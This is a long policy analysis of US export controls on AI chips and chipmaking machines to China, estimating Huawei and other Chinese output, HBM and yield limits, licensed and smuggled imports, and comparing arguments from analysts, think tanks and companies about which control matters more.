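The IDC figures come from a market research report described in Baptista and Pan's Reuters article, *Nvidias China AI-chip share falls as Huawei closes gap, report finds*. By IDC's count, Huawei shipped more chips in the first half of 2025 than the Commerce Department thought it could make all year. Both figures can be right, because Huawei was drawing on its stock of TSMC dies. IDC may also include smaller Ascend chips that the department left out.

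AI Frontiers reported that a shell company working with Huawei got more than 2 million chips, presumably single dies, from TSMC. If a quarter of them failed in packaging, 2 million dies would be enough for 750,000 of Huawei's two-die 910C chips. The American Enterprise Institute expects Huawei to run out of the TSMC dies in 2026. Nobody outside Huawei and SMIC seems to know how many Ascends SMIC has made so far. McGuire pointed out that if TSMC made more of the Ascends than people think, enforcement of the controls was worse but SMIC's capacity is smaller.

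Huawei looks likely to exceed the 600,000 chips it planned for 2026, since it shipped nearly that many by June. ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* reports that its deputy chairman, Eric Xu, claims Ascend chips have overtaken Nvidia's in sales in China. IDC's figures for the first half still put Nvidia ahead, at 678,000 chips, although Huawei may have passed it since.

Four other Chinese companies, Cambricon, Hygon, Alibaba's chip unit and Baidu's Kunlunxin, together supplied about 380,000 of the 2.0 million AI chips shipped in China in that half-year, or 19%. Smaller Chinese makers and a few foreign ones supplied roughly another 19%. Most of these chips are weak. Alibaba compares its own with the H20, which has 15% of an H200's computing speed.

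We can estimate Chinese output for all of 2026 using a low case and a high case. In the low case, shipments in the second half equal those in the first, an Ascend is worth 0.5 of an H200, and each chip from the four smaller companies is worth 0.2. In the high case, shipments in the second half are 50% higher than in the first, an Ascend is worth 0.8, other chips are worth 0.3, and every unnamed maker is Chinese.

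- Low: 1.14 million × 0.5 + 0.76 million × 0.2 = 0.7 million H200-equivalents
- High: 1.43 million × 0.8 + 1.9 million × 0.3 = 1.7 million H200-equivalents

Other estimates are lower. *BIS Reverses Course*, a January 2026 blog post by the data-centre contractor Introl, describes 900,000 H200-equivalents as twice China's production capacity for the year, which implies a capacity of 450,000. The American Enterprise Institute puts China's capacity at 1–2% of the US-led industry's. Neither estimate would have included dies made by TSMC, so China's old stock of those dies may explain part of the gap with the higher estimates.

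TrendForce has a much higher forecast of 5 million high-end AI chips shipped in China in 2026, up 83%, according to *Several Chinese chipmakers post upbeat Q3 earnings* in Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. That apparently includes foreign chips. IDC expects growth of only 19%, and reaching 5 million from its half-year count would take another 3 million shipments in the second half. IDC's count is the safer basis because it covers chips that companies have already shipped.

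### Yield, memory and packaging

The earlier estimates for one scanner included losses in the fab but not in packaging. With 80 dies on a wafer, the 40% fab yield that industry insiders estimate for China and a 75% packaging yield, one wafer gives 80 × 0.4 × 0.75 ÷ 2 = 12 two-die chips. At the usual 80% fab yield, it would give 24. McGuire, who is more pessimistic, called a 30% fab yield generous and thought the true figure could be 10%, with half the packages also failing, in which case one wafer would give two chips.

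Whether wafers are scarce depends on SMIC's yields. To make 1.1 million two-die chips a year, SMIC would need about 7,600 wafers a month on the first set of yields and 46,000 on McGuire's lowest. It also has to make the processors for Huawei's phones, which McGuire puts at more than 50 million a year. If each processor takes up 110 square millimetres and defects are as common as SemiAnalysis estimates, the phones need about 100,000 wafers a year, roughly as many as the 1.1 million AI chips would at a 40% yield. That fits McGuire's assumption that half of SMIC's advanced wafers go to AI chips.

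Low packaging yields make a shortage of memory worse, because if one connection fails, the plant may lose all the dies and HBM stacks in the package. A 910C has eight HBM stacks, so at a packaging yield of 75%, making a million working chips takes 10.7 million stacks, of which 2.7 million are wasted.

HBM appears to be the tightest limit in late 2026. No Chinese maker yet produces it in volume, according to *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026). CXMT, the closest, has reportedly begun trial production of HBM3E, a recent version. Huawei says its Ascend 950 chips use HBM of its own design, but doesn't say who makes it. Chinese firms have bought Korean and American HBM on the grey market since the United States restricted it in December 2024, according to a Reuters report relayed by CNews in *Китай в полтора раза поднял цены на чипы для ИИ* (2026).

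Prices also suggest a memory shortage. In September 2026 Huawei was asking over 250,000 yuan (about $37,000) for a 950DT, 20–50% more than two months before, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (2026). Cambricon, MetaX and Iluvatar CoreX raised their prices by similar amounts. According to CNews, the price of the 910C had risen by about 22% since the start of the year and that of the 950PR by about a third. The price of the 950DT, which has the fastest memory of the three, rose at least roughly as much in two months as the 910C's did in eight. A wafer shortage would also raise prices, but it wouldn't explain this pattern as well.

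Some sources point to bottlenecks other than memory. The American Enterprise Institute considers processor die production China's most consequential bottleneck and the hardest to overcome, and Brown pointed to etching and deposition machines. *China's AI chips hit three walls* (Li, 2026) also lists packaging and the connections between chips. Xu admits only that Huawei's capacity can't meet demand even within China, and *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) likewise reports a general supply shortage.

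The memory shortage may not last. CXMT plans to devote 20% of its DRAM capacity to HBM, according to OhmyNews. If this comes to 50,000 wafers a month, each with 500 memory dies, and half the dies survive production and stacking, CXMT could make nearly 19 million eight-die stacks a year. That would be enough for about 1.8 million chips like the 910C after packaging losses. The supply of processor dies might then be the limit again. But CXMT has yet to show that it can make HBM in quantity, and it has a reason to shift capacity slowly because ordinary memory is now very profitable.

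### Licensed, smuggled and rented chips

The best evidence on licensed imports is the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026), which came with the licensing records. Nvidia and AMD asked to sell China 3.4 million chips, and by May BIS had approved nearly 880,000, about a quarter of them. Freedom Bunker's *Revealed* (2026) adds that the approved chips were spread over 21 applications. Besides the chips for Tencent and Alibaba, BIS approved 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD.

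Beijing approved fewer chips. In January 2026 it cleared ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent to buy more than 400,000 H200s in total (Edwards, 2026, *China approves import of high-end Nvidia AI chips*). By July it was reportedly planning to allow fewer than 200,000.

Deliveries were smaller still. ServerNews reports that H200s for China made up less than 1% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the quarter to July. That revenue was $89 billion, according to Fortune, so the H200s brought in under $890 million. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of them and similar chips in the following quarter, before halting sales. At $25,000 to $37,000 a chip, sales over the two quarters come to between 65,000 and 130,000 chips, or 7–15% of the number approved. AMD's deliveries are unknown. The reported Hong Kong stockpile of 600,000 would mean a far larger total, but it is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts.

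Even delivered chips may not be in use, because Beijing wants many of them kept outside the mainland. The buyers named on the licences may not be the real users. Mast says two companies named in Nvidia's licence applications are fronts for smuggling.

Nvidia shipped 678,000 chips in the first half of 2026, by IDC's count. These are very unlikely to have been licensed H200s, but IDC doesn't say which models they were or whether it included smuggled ones. If all were weak enough to need no licence, each has at most 30% of an H200's computing speed, and together they equal at most about 200,000 H200s. If many were smuggled Blackwell chips, the total could be several times higher. The more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 cards on order would add the equivalent of at most about 900,000 H200s.

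CNAS estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. Amodei had argued that smugglers could hide a $1 billion trade but would struggle to hide a $10 billion one, and that a million chips would be physically difficult to smuggle. At $30,000 each, 140,000 chips cost about $4 billion. Smuggling may therefore already have exceeded the amount he thought easy to hide, but at that rate it would take about seven years to bring in a million chips.

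Rented chips are the least certain source. If about 24% of China's computing capacity is abroad, as Indian Defense News reported, China can use about 950,000 H200-equivalents there for every 3 million at home. The remote-access rule of November 2026 could cut off much of this capacity.

| Source of supply | Approved, ordered or planned | Delivered | H200-equivalents delivered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei, 2026 | 800,000 to 1.6 million | 1.1–1.4 million | 0.6–1.1 million (arithmetic) |
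| Other Chinese makers, 2026 | – | 0.8–1.9 million | 0.15–0.6 million (arithmetic) |
| Licensed Nvidia chips, to October 2026 | About 880,000, including AMD's | 65,000–130,000 (arithmetic) | 65,000–130,000 |
| Other Nvidia chips, first half of 2026 | More than 3 million ordered | Up to 678,000 | Up to 200,000 if none were smuggled |
| Smuggled chips, 2024 | – | 10,000 to several hundred thousand | About the same |
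| Rented chips abroad, late 2026 | – | About 24% of all capacity | Depends on the fleet at home |

By a simple count, China already has millions of AI chips. It probably added the equivalent of 0.8 to 2 million H200s in 2026, not counting smuggled and rented chips. McGuire cites Huang as saying that Nvidia made about 5 million chips in 2025. If all of those had been B200s, they would have equalled more than 11 million H200s.

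### Four cases

The number of chips each control keeps from China depends on what would happen without that control. The estimates below count only the chips China would add from the start of 2027, because the chips it already has are the same in every case. They exclude smuggled chips, rented chips, and chips too weak to need a licence.

"Chip control" here means China can't buy H200s or better chips. Without it, China can buy chips of the H200's class but not newer ones. "Machine control" means Chinese fabs can't buy new foreign machines for making advanced chips, including immersion scanners, which is tighter than today's rules. Without it, they can buy any chipmaking machine, including EUV machines.

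| Input | Low | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese output in 2026, H200-equivalents | 0.7 million | 1.7 million | Arithmetic from IDC's counts |
| Yearly growth of output with machine control | 0% | 40% | Assumption |
| Yearly growth without it, from 2028 | 50% | 100% | Assumption |
| Yearly chip imports without chip control | 0.2 million | 3.4 million | Beijing's reported limit in July; US licence applications |

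Huawei's shipments grew by about 90% in the year to mid-2026. But old TSMC dies and foreign HBM supplied part of that growth, so 40% growth seems a reasonable upper figure for a country that can't buy new machines. On these assumptions, new machines make no difference in 2027, because a fab needs months to install and tune them and about three more to finish its first wafers. The high figure for imports, 3.4 million chips, is very generous. At $25,000 each, they would cost $85 billion a year, while CNews puts the whole Chinese market for AI chips at $50 billion.

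If output in 2026 is *D* and grows by a factor *g* each year, total output over the following *n* years is *D* × (*g* + *g*² + … + *gⁿ*). In the low case with machine control, output stays flat (*g* = 1), so the five-year total is 0.7 million × 5, or 3.5 million. All the results are calculated by arithmetic and given in millions of H200-equivalents.

| Case | Added in 2027 | Added from 2027 to 2031 |
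|---|---|---|
| Both controls | 0.7–2.4 | 3.5–26 |
| Chip control only | 0.7–2.4 | 9–74 |
| Machine control only | 0.9–5.8 | 4.5–43 |
| Neither control | 0.9–5.8 | 10–91 |

In the first year, the chip control reduces China's supply by between 0.2 and 3.4 million H200s, while the machine control has no effect. Over five years, the machine control reduces supply more, by about 6 million H200-equivalents in the low case and 48 million in the high case, compared with 1 million and 17 million for the chip control. The machine control's total overtakes the chip control's in 2029 in the low case and in 2030 in the high case.

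The ranges are very wide, mostly because of the growth rates. The high case favours the machine control only if selling machines makes Chinese output grow by more than about 68% a year, while in the low case the threshold is 13%. If Chinese toolmakers replaced foreign machines so quickly that output grew equally fast with or without the machine control, the control would withhold nothing, even over five years.

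Beijing's import policy matters most in the first year. If Beijing limits imports to 200,000 chips, lifting the chip control would add little, because China would refuse most of the chips Washington is withholding. The estimates assume that imports don't take customers from Huawei. If they did, Huawei's output would grow more slowly, and the chip control would reduce China's total supply by less.

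The five-year result could reverse depending on which generation of chips is on sale. If Washington let the permitted chips improve by 40% a year instead of holding them at the H200's level, the chip control would withhold 37 million H200-equivalents in the high case. If it also started with the B200 instead of the H200, the total would be about 85 million, more than the machine control's 48 million.

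A ban on servicing chipmaking machines would make the equipment control take effect sooner. If it halved Chinese chip output in 2027, China would lose between 0.35 and 1.2 million H200-equivalents that year. That is comparable to the loss from a ban on chip sales, unless Beijing would otherwise allow large-scale chip imports.

HBM complicates the division between the chip and equipment controls because American rules group it with finished chips. If Washington allowed HBM sales, Huawei could soon package more of its own dies. About 10.7 million stacks would be enough for a million 910Cs, or 800,000 H200-equivalents, without any new machines in Chinese fabs. So the first-year effect of lifting the chip control could be much larger than 200,000 even if Beijing kept refusing Nvidia's processors.

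Even with both controls, China would probably add a million H200-equivalents within a year and a half, so neither control keeps it below Amodei's number for long if that number stays fixed. But China's output would probably still be much smaller than the American companies' supply. If Nvidia's output grows by 72% a year from 11 million H200-equivalents in 2025, the slow case used earlier for a rival's capacity, it would reach about 285 million in 2031. Chinese output that year would be about 9 million in the high case with machine control, or 3% of Nvidia's, and 38 million without it, or 13%.

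McGuire reached a similar conclusion for 2027 by comparing Huawei's and Nvidia's published plans. He calculated that Huawei would need to make about 200 million chips that year to match Nvidia. At a fab yield of 30% and a packaging yield of 75%, that would take 11 million wafers, while TSMC's entire output is about 17 million a year.

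## Should the chips be sold and the machines withheld?

Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, thinks the United States should sell China chips but withhold chipmaking machines. In *AI Promise and Chip Precariousness* (February 2025), he proposed letting Chinese companies buy Nvidia's best chips and letting TSMC make chips to Chinese designs, including Huawei's. He would also close the loopholes in the equipment controls so that SMIC and other Chinese fabs fall further behind.

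Thompson's reason was Taiwan. American AI companies depend on chips that TSMC makes within range of Chinese missiles. As long as China needs TSMC too, it has a strong reason to avoid a war that would destroy the company. Thompson thought the chip controls were making China less dependent on Taiwan while the United States became more dependent. He admitted that his plan would unleash Chinese AI, and that he found some of his own ideas distasteful or dangerous. In January 2026, in Stratechery's *TSMC Risk*, he added that if the United States alone had militarily decisive AI, China's best move would be to destroy TSMC.

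ITIF, a Washington think tank, favours a similar policy for commercial reasons. Its paper *Overly Stringent Export Controls Chip Away at American AI Leadership*, written soon after the H20 ban of April 2025, argues that chip companies need worldwide sales to pay for their next products, and that bans hand customers to Huawei. ITIF would keep allied controls on the most advanced machines because it is "much easier to control the fishing rod than the fish". The paper names only EUV machines, so it's unclear whether ITIF would also withhold the immersion scanners that China uses to make AI chips today.

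Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* (2026) makes a third case for selling chips. It accepts that a strict chip ban made sense if superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at every mental task, was a few years away and a short delay would give the United States a permanent lead. But it argues that progress has since levelled off, so a ban now mainly costs American companies sales. It doesn't discuss machines.

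McGuire and Anthropic would withhold both. McGuire thinks the chip control depends on the machine control, since Washington can deny China AI chips only as long as China can't make them. He would bar sales to China of any machine that can process 300-millimetre wafers, the size all advanced fabs use. In *2028* (2026), Anthropic says it expects transformative AI by 2028. It wants tighter controls on machines and on smuggled and rented chips, and thinks these could help put American models 12 to 24 months ahead of Chinese ones.

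ASML wants to keep selling its older scanners, and the Dutch government wants to decide for itself which sales to allow. ASML mainly argues that a ban would speed up Chinese rivals. McGuire points out that ASML's chief executive has said China is 10 to 15 years from matching the company's most advanced machines. Both claims could be true, because the dispute is about older machines, which are easier to copy.

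Nvidia's case comes mostly from Jensen Huang. In an April 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said China already had enough computing power to train a model like Anthropic's Mythos, which is unusually good at finding security flaws. He said China could make up for slower chips by connecting four or ten times as many. Smith (2026), in *Scoring the Jensen-Dwarkesh debate*, replied that if that were true, AI companies would not pay such high prices for Nvidia's chips, and China would not need them. Huang also said in the interview that Chinese researchers are "limited in compute". Connecting more chips does help, but Huawei can't yet make four or ten times as many chips as Nvidia.

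Beijing objects to both controls but seems to want the machines more. It limits imports of the H200 while Chinese fabs buy scanners in large numbers, the opposite of what Thompson wants China to do.

| Who | Finished chips | Machines | Interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thompson | Sell the best | Withhold | Has lived in Taipei on and off for two decades |
| ITIF | Sell, except to the military | Withhold the most advanced | Takes funding from technology companies |
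| Brookings | Sell under licence | – | Has a wide range of donors |
| McGuire | Withhold | Withhold | Worked on export controls in government |
| Anthropic | Withhold | Withhold | Competes with Chinese AI companies |
| Nvidia | Sell | – | Earns revenue from the chips |
| ASML and the Dutch government | – | Keep selling older ones | ASML is one of the country's largest companies |
| Beijing | Limit imports | Buy | Wants customers for Huawei and machines for SMIC |

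Commercial interests also divide the American technology industry. According to The Washington Post's *Trump’s Nvidia decision puts spotlight on fight over chip exports*, a ban on machines hurts toolmakers but helps chipmakers with Chinese competitors, while a ban on chips hurts chip designers but helps American cloud companies. Some large technology firms have changed sides on export controls as a result.

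### The argument from reversibility

Neither Thompson nor ITIF argues explicitly from reversibility, but the argument would support both of them. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Washington can stop chip sales later, and would do so if they became dangerous.
2. The chips delivered by then would leave China with no important lasting gain.
3. A machine, once sold, goes on making chips for years, and nobody can take it back.
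4. Chip sales keep China dependent on American suppliers, so a later cut-off would hurt.
5. The United States should therefore sell chips and withhold machines.

The claim about machines mostly holds up. A servicing ban could prevent much of a scanner's remaining output, but it would need Dutch and Japanese cooperation and wouldn't remove the chips already made. The claims about chips are weaker. Even if chip sales were perfectly reversible, that would only make them safe to try, and the United States would still need a reason to sell, such as revenue, China's dependence or Thompson's hope of protecting Taiwan.

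### Would Washington stop the sales?

Washington banned sales of the H20 chip in April 2025 but relented about three months later. It began issuing licences in August, after Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of the revenue, according to ITIF's *Export Controls Should Advance US Semiconductor Leadership* (2025). Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* attributes the reversal partly to Nvidia's persuasion and partly to pressure from China, including its licensing of raw materials and its antitrust investigations. The case shows that both the seller and the buyer can push for sales to resume, though a future president might hold out longer over a chip that seemed more dangerous than the H20.

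The government now also earns money from the sales. At $25,000 to $37,000 a chip, the 25% duty on a million H200s would bring in $6–9 billion. That is very little compared with the federal budget, but officials who wanted to keep allowing the sales could cite the revenue as a reason.

Nvidia's influence in Washington may delay export restrictions, but the events of November 2026 show that it doesn't prevent all of them. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Treasury, State and Defense had agreed on stricter export rules but Commerce had held them up (finanzen.at, *NVIDIA-Aktie*, 2026). President Trump called in to an Nvidia board meeting and, by his own account, persuaded the directors to reinstate Huang (Engadget, *Commerce Department adds Megaspeed to trade blacklist*). Yet in the same month the government put Megaspeed on the Entity List and restricted rented chips.

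Nvidia can also afford to lose its Chinese sales at present. *Nvidia rules out Huang's return, forms export compliance panel* (Tao and Chi, 2026) reports that its revenue rose 103% in the quarter to October, from $57 billion a year earlier. The $2.4 billion of licensed chips it sold to China was only about 2% of the total. If China provided a fifth of Nvidia's revenue, stopping the sales would be a much harder decision. The policy is therefore easiest to reverse while sales are small, which is also when it brings in the least money and creates the least dependence.

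Every major toolmaker gets about 40% of its revenue from China, by McGuire's figures, and Thompson himself blames the size of that market for the loopholes in the equipment controls. If he is right, selling chips on the scale he wants would create the same pressure for loopholes in any later chip ban. BIS did cut off advanced Chinese fabs in 2022 despite the toolmakers' losses, so a cut-off would still be possible, but dependence on Chinese customers seems likely to make it late and incomplete.

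### What would China keep after a cut-off?

A trained model is a file, and China would keep every model it had trained before the sales stopped. As of August 2026, each Chinese buyer's licensed allowance was thought to be up to 100,000 H200s. An H200 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second on the 16-bit numbers common in training. If 100,000 of them ran for 90 days (7.8 million seconds) at 40% of that speed, they would perform:

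100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 million ≈ 3 × 10²⁶ operations

Anthropic told the AI commentator Ethan Mollick, whom Thompson quotes, that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the strongest models of early 2025, took less than 10²⁶ operations to train. One company's allowance would therefore be enough to train a model with more than three times as much computation within three months. Newer American models presumably take much more, so the Chinese model wouldn't necessarily be at the frontier, but Washington couldn't take it back.

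How much this matters depends on what China wants the model for. *US Export Controls on AI and Semiconductors*, a brief from ICLE, a US law and economics centre, quotes Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis as saying that training a model does "effectively nothing" by itself. To raise economic growth or military strength, a country has to run the model on a huge scale, which takes chips. In that case a cut-off would still hurt China, though it could go on using the chips it already had. Finding flaws in other countries' software probably takes far fewer chips, so if that is the main danger, a cut-off after the model exists comes too late.

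Anthropic says that more chips also bring a lasting gain in training methods, because a company can run more experiments and keep the better methods it finds after the supply of chips stops. This effect should grow as AI models do more of the research themselves. But Anthropic also says that Chinese companies already copy American models by collecting their answers through thousands of fraudulent accounts. If copying is as effective as Anthropic says, China would get some of these gains without buying any chips, though Anthropic adds that copying on that scale also takes a minimum amount of computing power.

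These effects are hard to quantify, but they are a reason not to sell chips on the theory that a later government can stop. The claim that China would be left with nothing important is believable only if the danger comes from years of large-scale AI use, or if Washington stops selling early.

### Would sales keep China dependent?

Trump administration officials who support chip sales say that selling will keep Chinese developers "addicted to the American technology stack", a phrase quoted by Just Security, an online law and policy journal. The journal accepts that Nvidia's networking equipment and software make switching costly, but doubts that this would last. Brookings' *How overly aggressive bans on AI chip exports to China can backfire* (2025) argues that denying China American chips pushes it to build its own.

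Both arguments would be stronger if Chinese companies could buy whatever they wanted. Thompson predicted that Huawei would prefer TSMC's chips to SMIC's. Huawei's engineers probably would, but Beijing has shown with the H200 that it will refuse good American chips to protect demand for Chinese ones. Anthropic quotes an executive at a large Chinese cloud company who called the effect of supplying American chips "huge, really huge" and dismissed the worry that imports would slow China's drive for self-sufficiency. He may be right to dismiss it, if Beijing reserves enough of the market for Huawei. But his company wanted the chips, so he had a reason to play down that worry.

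Beijing can also choose how dependent to become. If it let imports supply a fifth of the AI chips China adds each year, a cut-off would reduce new supply by that much, which would be painful but bearable, and Huawei would keep the rest of the market. If Washington openly says it can stop sales, Beijing has even more reason to keep the share low and to stockpile. Dependence would give Washington leverage only if Beijing were careless or had no alternative, and Beijing doesn't seem careless about chips.

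Nvidia's dependence on Chinese sales could also give Beijing leverage over the company. A company with large revenue in China has more to lose from an antitrust investigation there, and more reason to lobby in Washington on Beijing's side.

Anthropic describes how selling American chips to China could help Huawei abroad even if Huawei lost customers at home. If American chips met more of China's demand, Huawei would have more chips to export and could equip cheap data centres in poorer countries. Huawei currently can't meet demand even within China, so this seems like a problem for later.

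Thompson's argument about Taiwan also requires China to stay dependent on the island, but AI chips are only part of what China needs from it. According to McGuire, China imported $385 billion of semiconductors in 2024, more than it spent on oil. Its market for AI chips is about $50 billion a year. Many of the other imported chips come from Taiwan, and China would lose them in a war whether or not it could buy Nvidia's processors. The ban on AI chips therefore removes less of the deterrent than Thompson implies, though AI chips may come to matter more to Beijing than their price suggests.

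Relying on sales to deter a war has a further problem. Delivered chips lose relative value because the United States keeps adding newer ones. If a war destroyed TSMC, American supply would nearly stop growing, and the chips already in China would hold their relative value for much longer. Large sales before a war would therefore reduce the harm it would do to China. Sales still seem likely to give Beijing more to lose from a war than a complete ban would, but not as much more as the number of chips sold might suggest.

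### How soon will decisive AI arrive?

Much of the disagreement is about when AI will become powerful enough to decide the contest between the two countries. Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser when the 2022 controls began, favours strict controls. The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025) quotes him as saying the United States should never give up the military and intelligence advantages of frontier AI. But according to Brookings, he and Tal Feldman wrote in January 2026 that many decisions about chip controls depend on whether AI will advance quickly to superintelligence or stall for a long time.

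ICLE describes two scenarios. If transformative AI arrives within two or three years, denying China chips limits how widely it can use that AI. If it takes ten years or more, China will probably have learned to make its own chips, and the controls will mainly have cost American companies money and sped up their rivals.

This table compares the controls at different dates, using the earlier estimates of how many chips each one withholds. It shows the share each control withholds of the computing power China would otherwise add from 2027 onwards, in the low and high cases.

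| Control | Removed by the end of 2027 | Removed by the end of 2031 |
|---|---|---|
| Chip control | 22–59% | 10–19% |
| Machine control | 0% | 53–56% |

Suppose that decisive AI arrives at the end of 2027 with probability *p*, and otherwise at the end of 2031, and that removing a given share of China's supply is equally valuable at either date. In the high case, the chip control removes more on average if:

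0.59*p* + 0.19(1 − *p*) > 0.53(1 − *p*)

Controls on chips matter more than controls on machines if *p*, the probability of decisive AI by the end of 2027, is above about 37%. In the low case, where Beijing allows few imports, *p* must be above about 68%. Someone who thinks decisive AI is more likely than not by then might therefore reasonably rank either control higher, depending on how many chips they expect Beijing to let in. Someone who gives it a 10% chance should care more about machines.

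Forecasts of when powerful AI will arrive differ widely. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher quoted by ICLE, noted in early 2025 that AI executives had their own incentives and had been predicting it within two years "for a while". He added a few years to their predictions to get 2030 or a little later. By then, on the earlier estimates, the controls on chipmaking machines would have withheld about as much as the controls on chips, or more.

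Later evidence goes against Brookings' claim that progress has levelled off. Two months after the claim appeared, Anthropic gave selected partners access to Mythos Preview. Anthropic says Firefox's developers used it to fix more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities, which doesn't rely on Anthropic's claims, also kept rising through September 2026 at about the rate of the previous two years. Steady progress doesn't prove that superintelligence is close, so Brookings could still be right to favour sales, but it would need a different reason for thinking superintelligence is far off.

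The case for the machine control would also weaken if decisive AI took very long to arrive. If ASML's chief executive is right about the 10 to 15 years, China might match the company's best machines between 2034 and 2039. Once Chinese fabs had enough of these Chinese machines, refusing to sell them foreign ones would achieve little. The chips China had failed to make in the 2020s would hardly matter by then, because they would be obsolete. The machine control is therefore most valuable if decisive AI arrives between about 2029 and the late 2030s.

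Whichever of these dates is right, security alone does not justify selling chips. Sales are most dangerous if AI becomes decisive soon. They do less harm if it takes a long time, but the case for them then depends on money or on Chinese dependence on imported chips, which Beijing is trying to avoid.

### What each policy would cost

ITIF worries that losses like Nvidia's on the H20 leave American companies with less to spend on new products. For the next few years, though, Nvidia can probably sell most of the same capacity elsewhere. In January 2026 TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said customers had told him that "silicon from TSMC is a bottleneck", according to *TSMC Risk*. A new fab takes two to three years to build, and he expected to increase capacity significantly only in 2028 and 2029. Until then, making a chip for China is likely to use capacity that could have made one for another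 customer. The trade-off isn't one for one, because Nvidia's newest chips use a newer TSMC process than the H200. But as long as the shortage lasts, a chip ban costs Nvidia much less than the size of the Chinese market suggests.

American cloud companies might even gain from a ban on chip exports. The Washington Post notes that they often earn a higher margin on AI services than the 25% the government takes on those exports. If Chinese companies use American chips to win customers from them, that 25% may not make up for what the rest of the American industry loses.

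Export controls on machines would probably cost toolmakers more than controls on chips would cost chip sellers, because toolmakers can't find other customers as easily. McGuire reports that in 2024 the three leading American toolmakers sold over $20 billion of equipment to China, ASML over $11.5 billion and Tokyo Electron over $5.5 billion. The American companies spend roughly an eighth of their revenue on research, so if they lost all their Chinese sales and cut research in proportion, they would spend about $2.5 billion a year less on it. That is the worst case, since customers elsewhere would need more machines if China made fewer chips.

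It is not yet clear how badly losing China would hurt American toolmakers. Some politicians have said the controls could put them in a "death spiral". SemiAnalysis, quoted by ICLE, answered in October 2024 that the 24 months under controls had been among the best in these companies' history, because other customers made up for lost sales within a few quarters. But Chinese fabs were also stockpiling equipment during those months, so the toolmakers had not really lost China. A ban on all equipment for 300-millimetre wafers would test them much more severely.

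American toolmakers also lose more when US allies don't impose the same controls. According to a congressional investigation cited by McGuire, ASML and Tokyo Electron more than tripled their revenue from Chinese customers that American companies couldn't supply from 2022 to 2024, while their total revenue from China grew by only 50%. The United States could reduce American toolmakers' losses by getting the Netherlands and Japan to match its rules.

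The least discussed drawback of withholding the machines is the effect on the supply of ordinary chips. McGuire expects China to make 47% of the world's chips at 28 nanometres and older by 2027, up from 34% in 2023, while the United States makes 4%. Almost 60% of the fabs for such chips that opened between 2023 and 2025 are in China. McGuire sees it as a benefit that his proposed ban would slow this growth, because China could otherwise threaten to cut off other countries' supply. That is a reasonable fear after the Nexperia dispute. But carmakers and appliance makers would have to get chips elsewhere, and if other countries didn't build fabs fast enough, prices would rise and shortages might follow.

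Thompson proposes that the American government subsidise fabs for ordinary chips. He says no company has a commercial reason to build them while TSMC can make the same chips in old factories whose equipment it paid off long ago. The new fabs would also buy machines from the toolmakers that had lost their Chinese customers. This would help with both problems but take years and a lot of public money. A narrower ban, covering immersion scanners but not other equipment for older chips, would cost less, though Chinese fabs also need immersion scanners for 28-nanometre chips.

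Selling chips could also make it harder to withhold machines. *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026), from the British think tank Chatham House, says that allies need a stable American position to follow, and that Washington's changes of policy upset industrial planning in the Netherlands, Taiwan and Japan. Following Thompson's advice would also strengthen the Dutch complaint of unfair treatment, because Washington would have to ask the Dutch government to give up more of ASML's sales to China, or overrule it, while Nvidia's sales there were growing.
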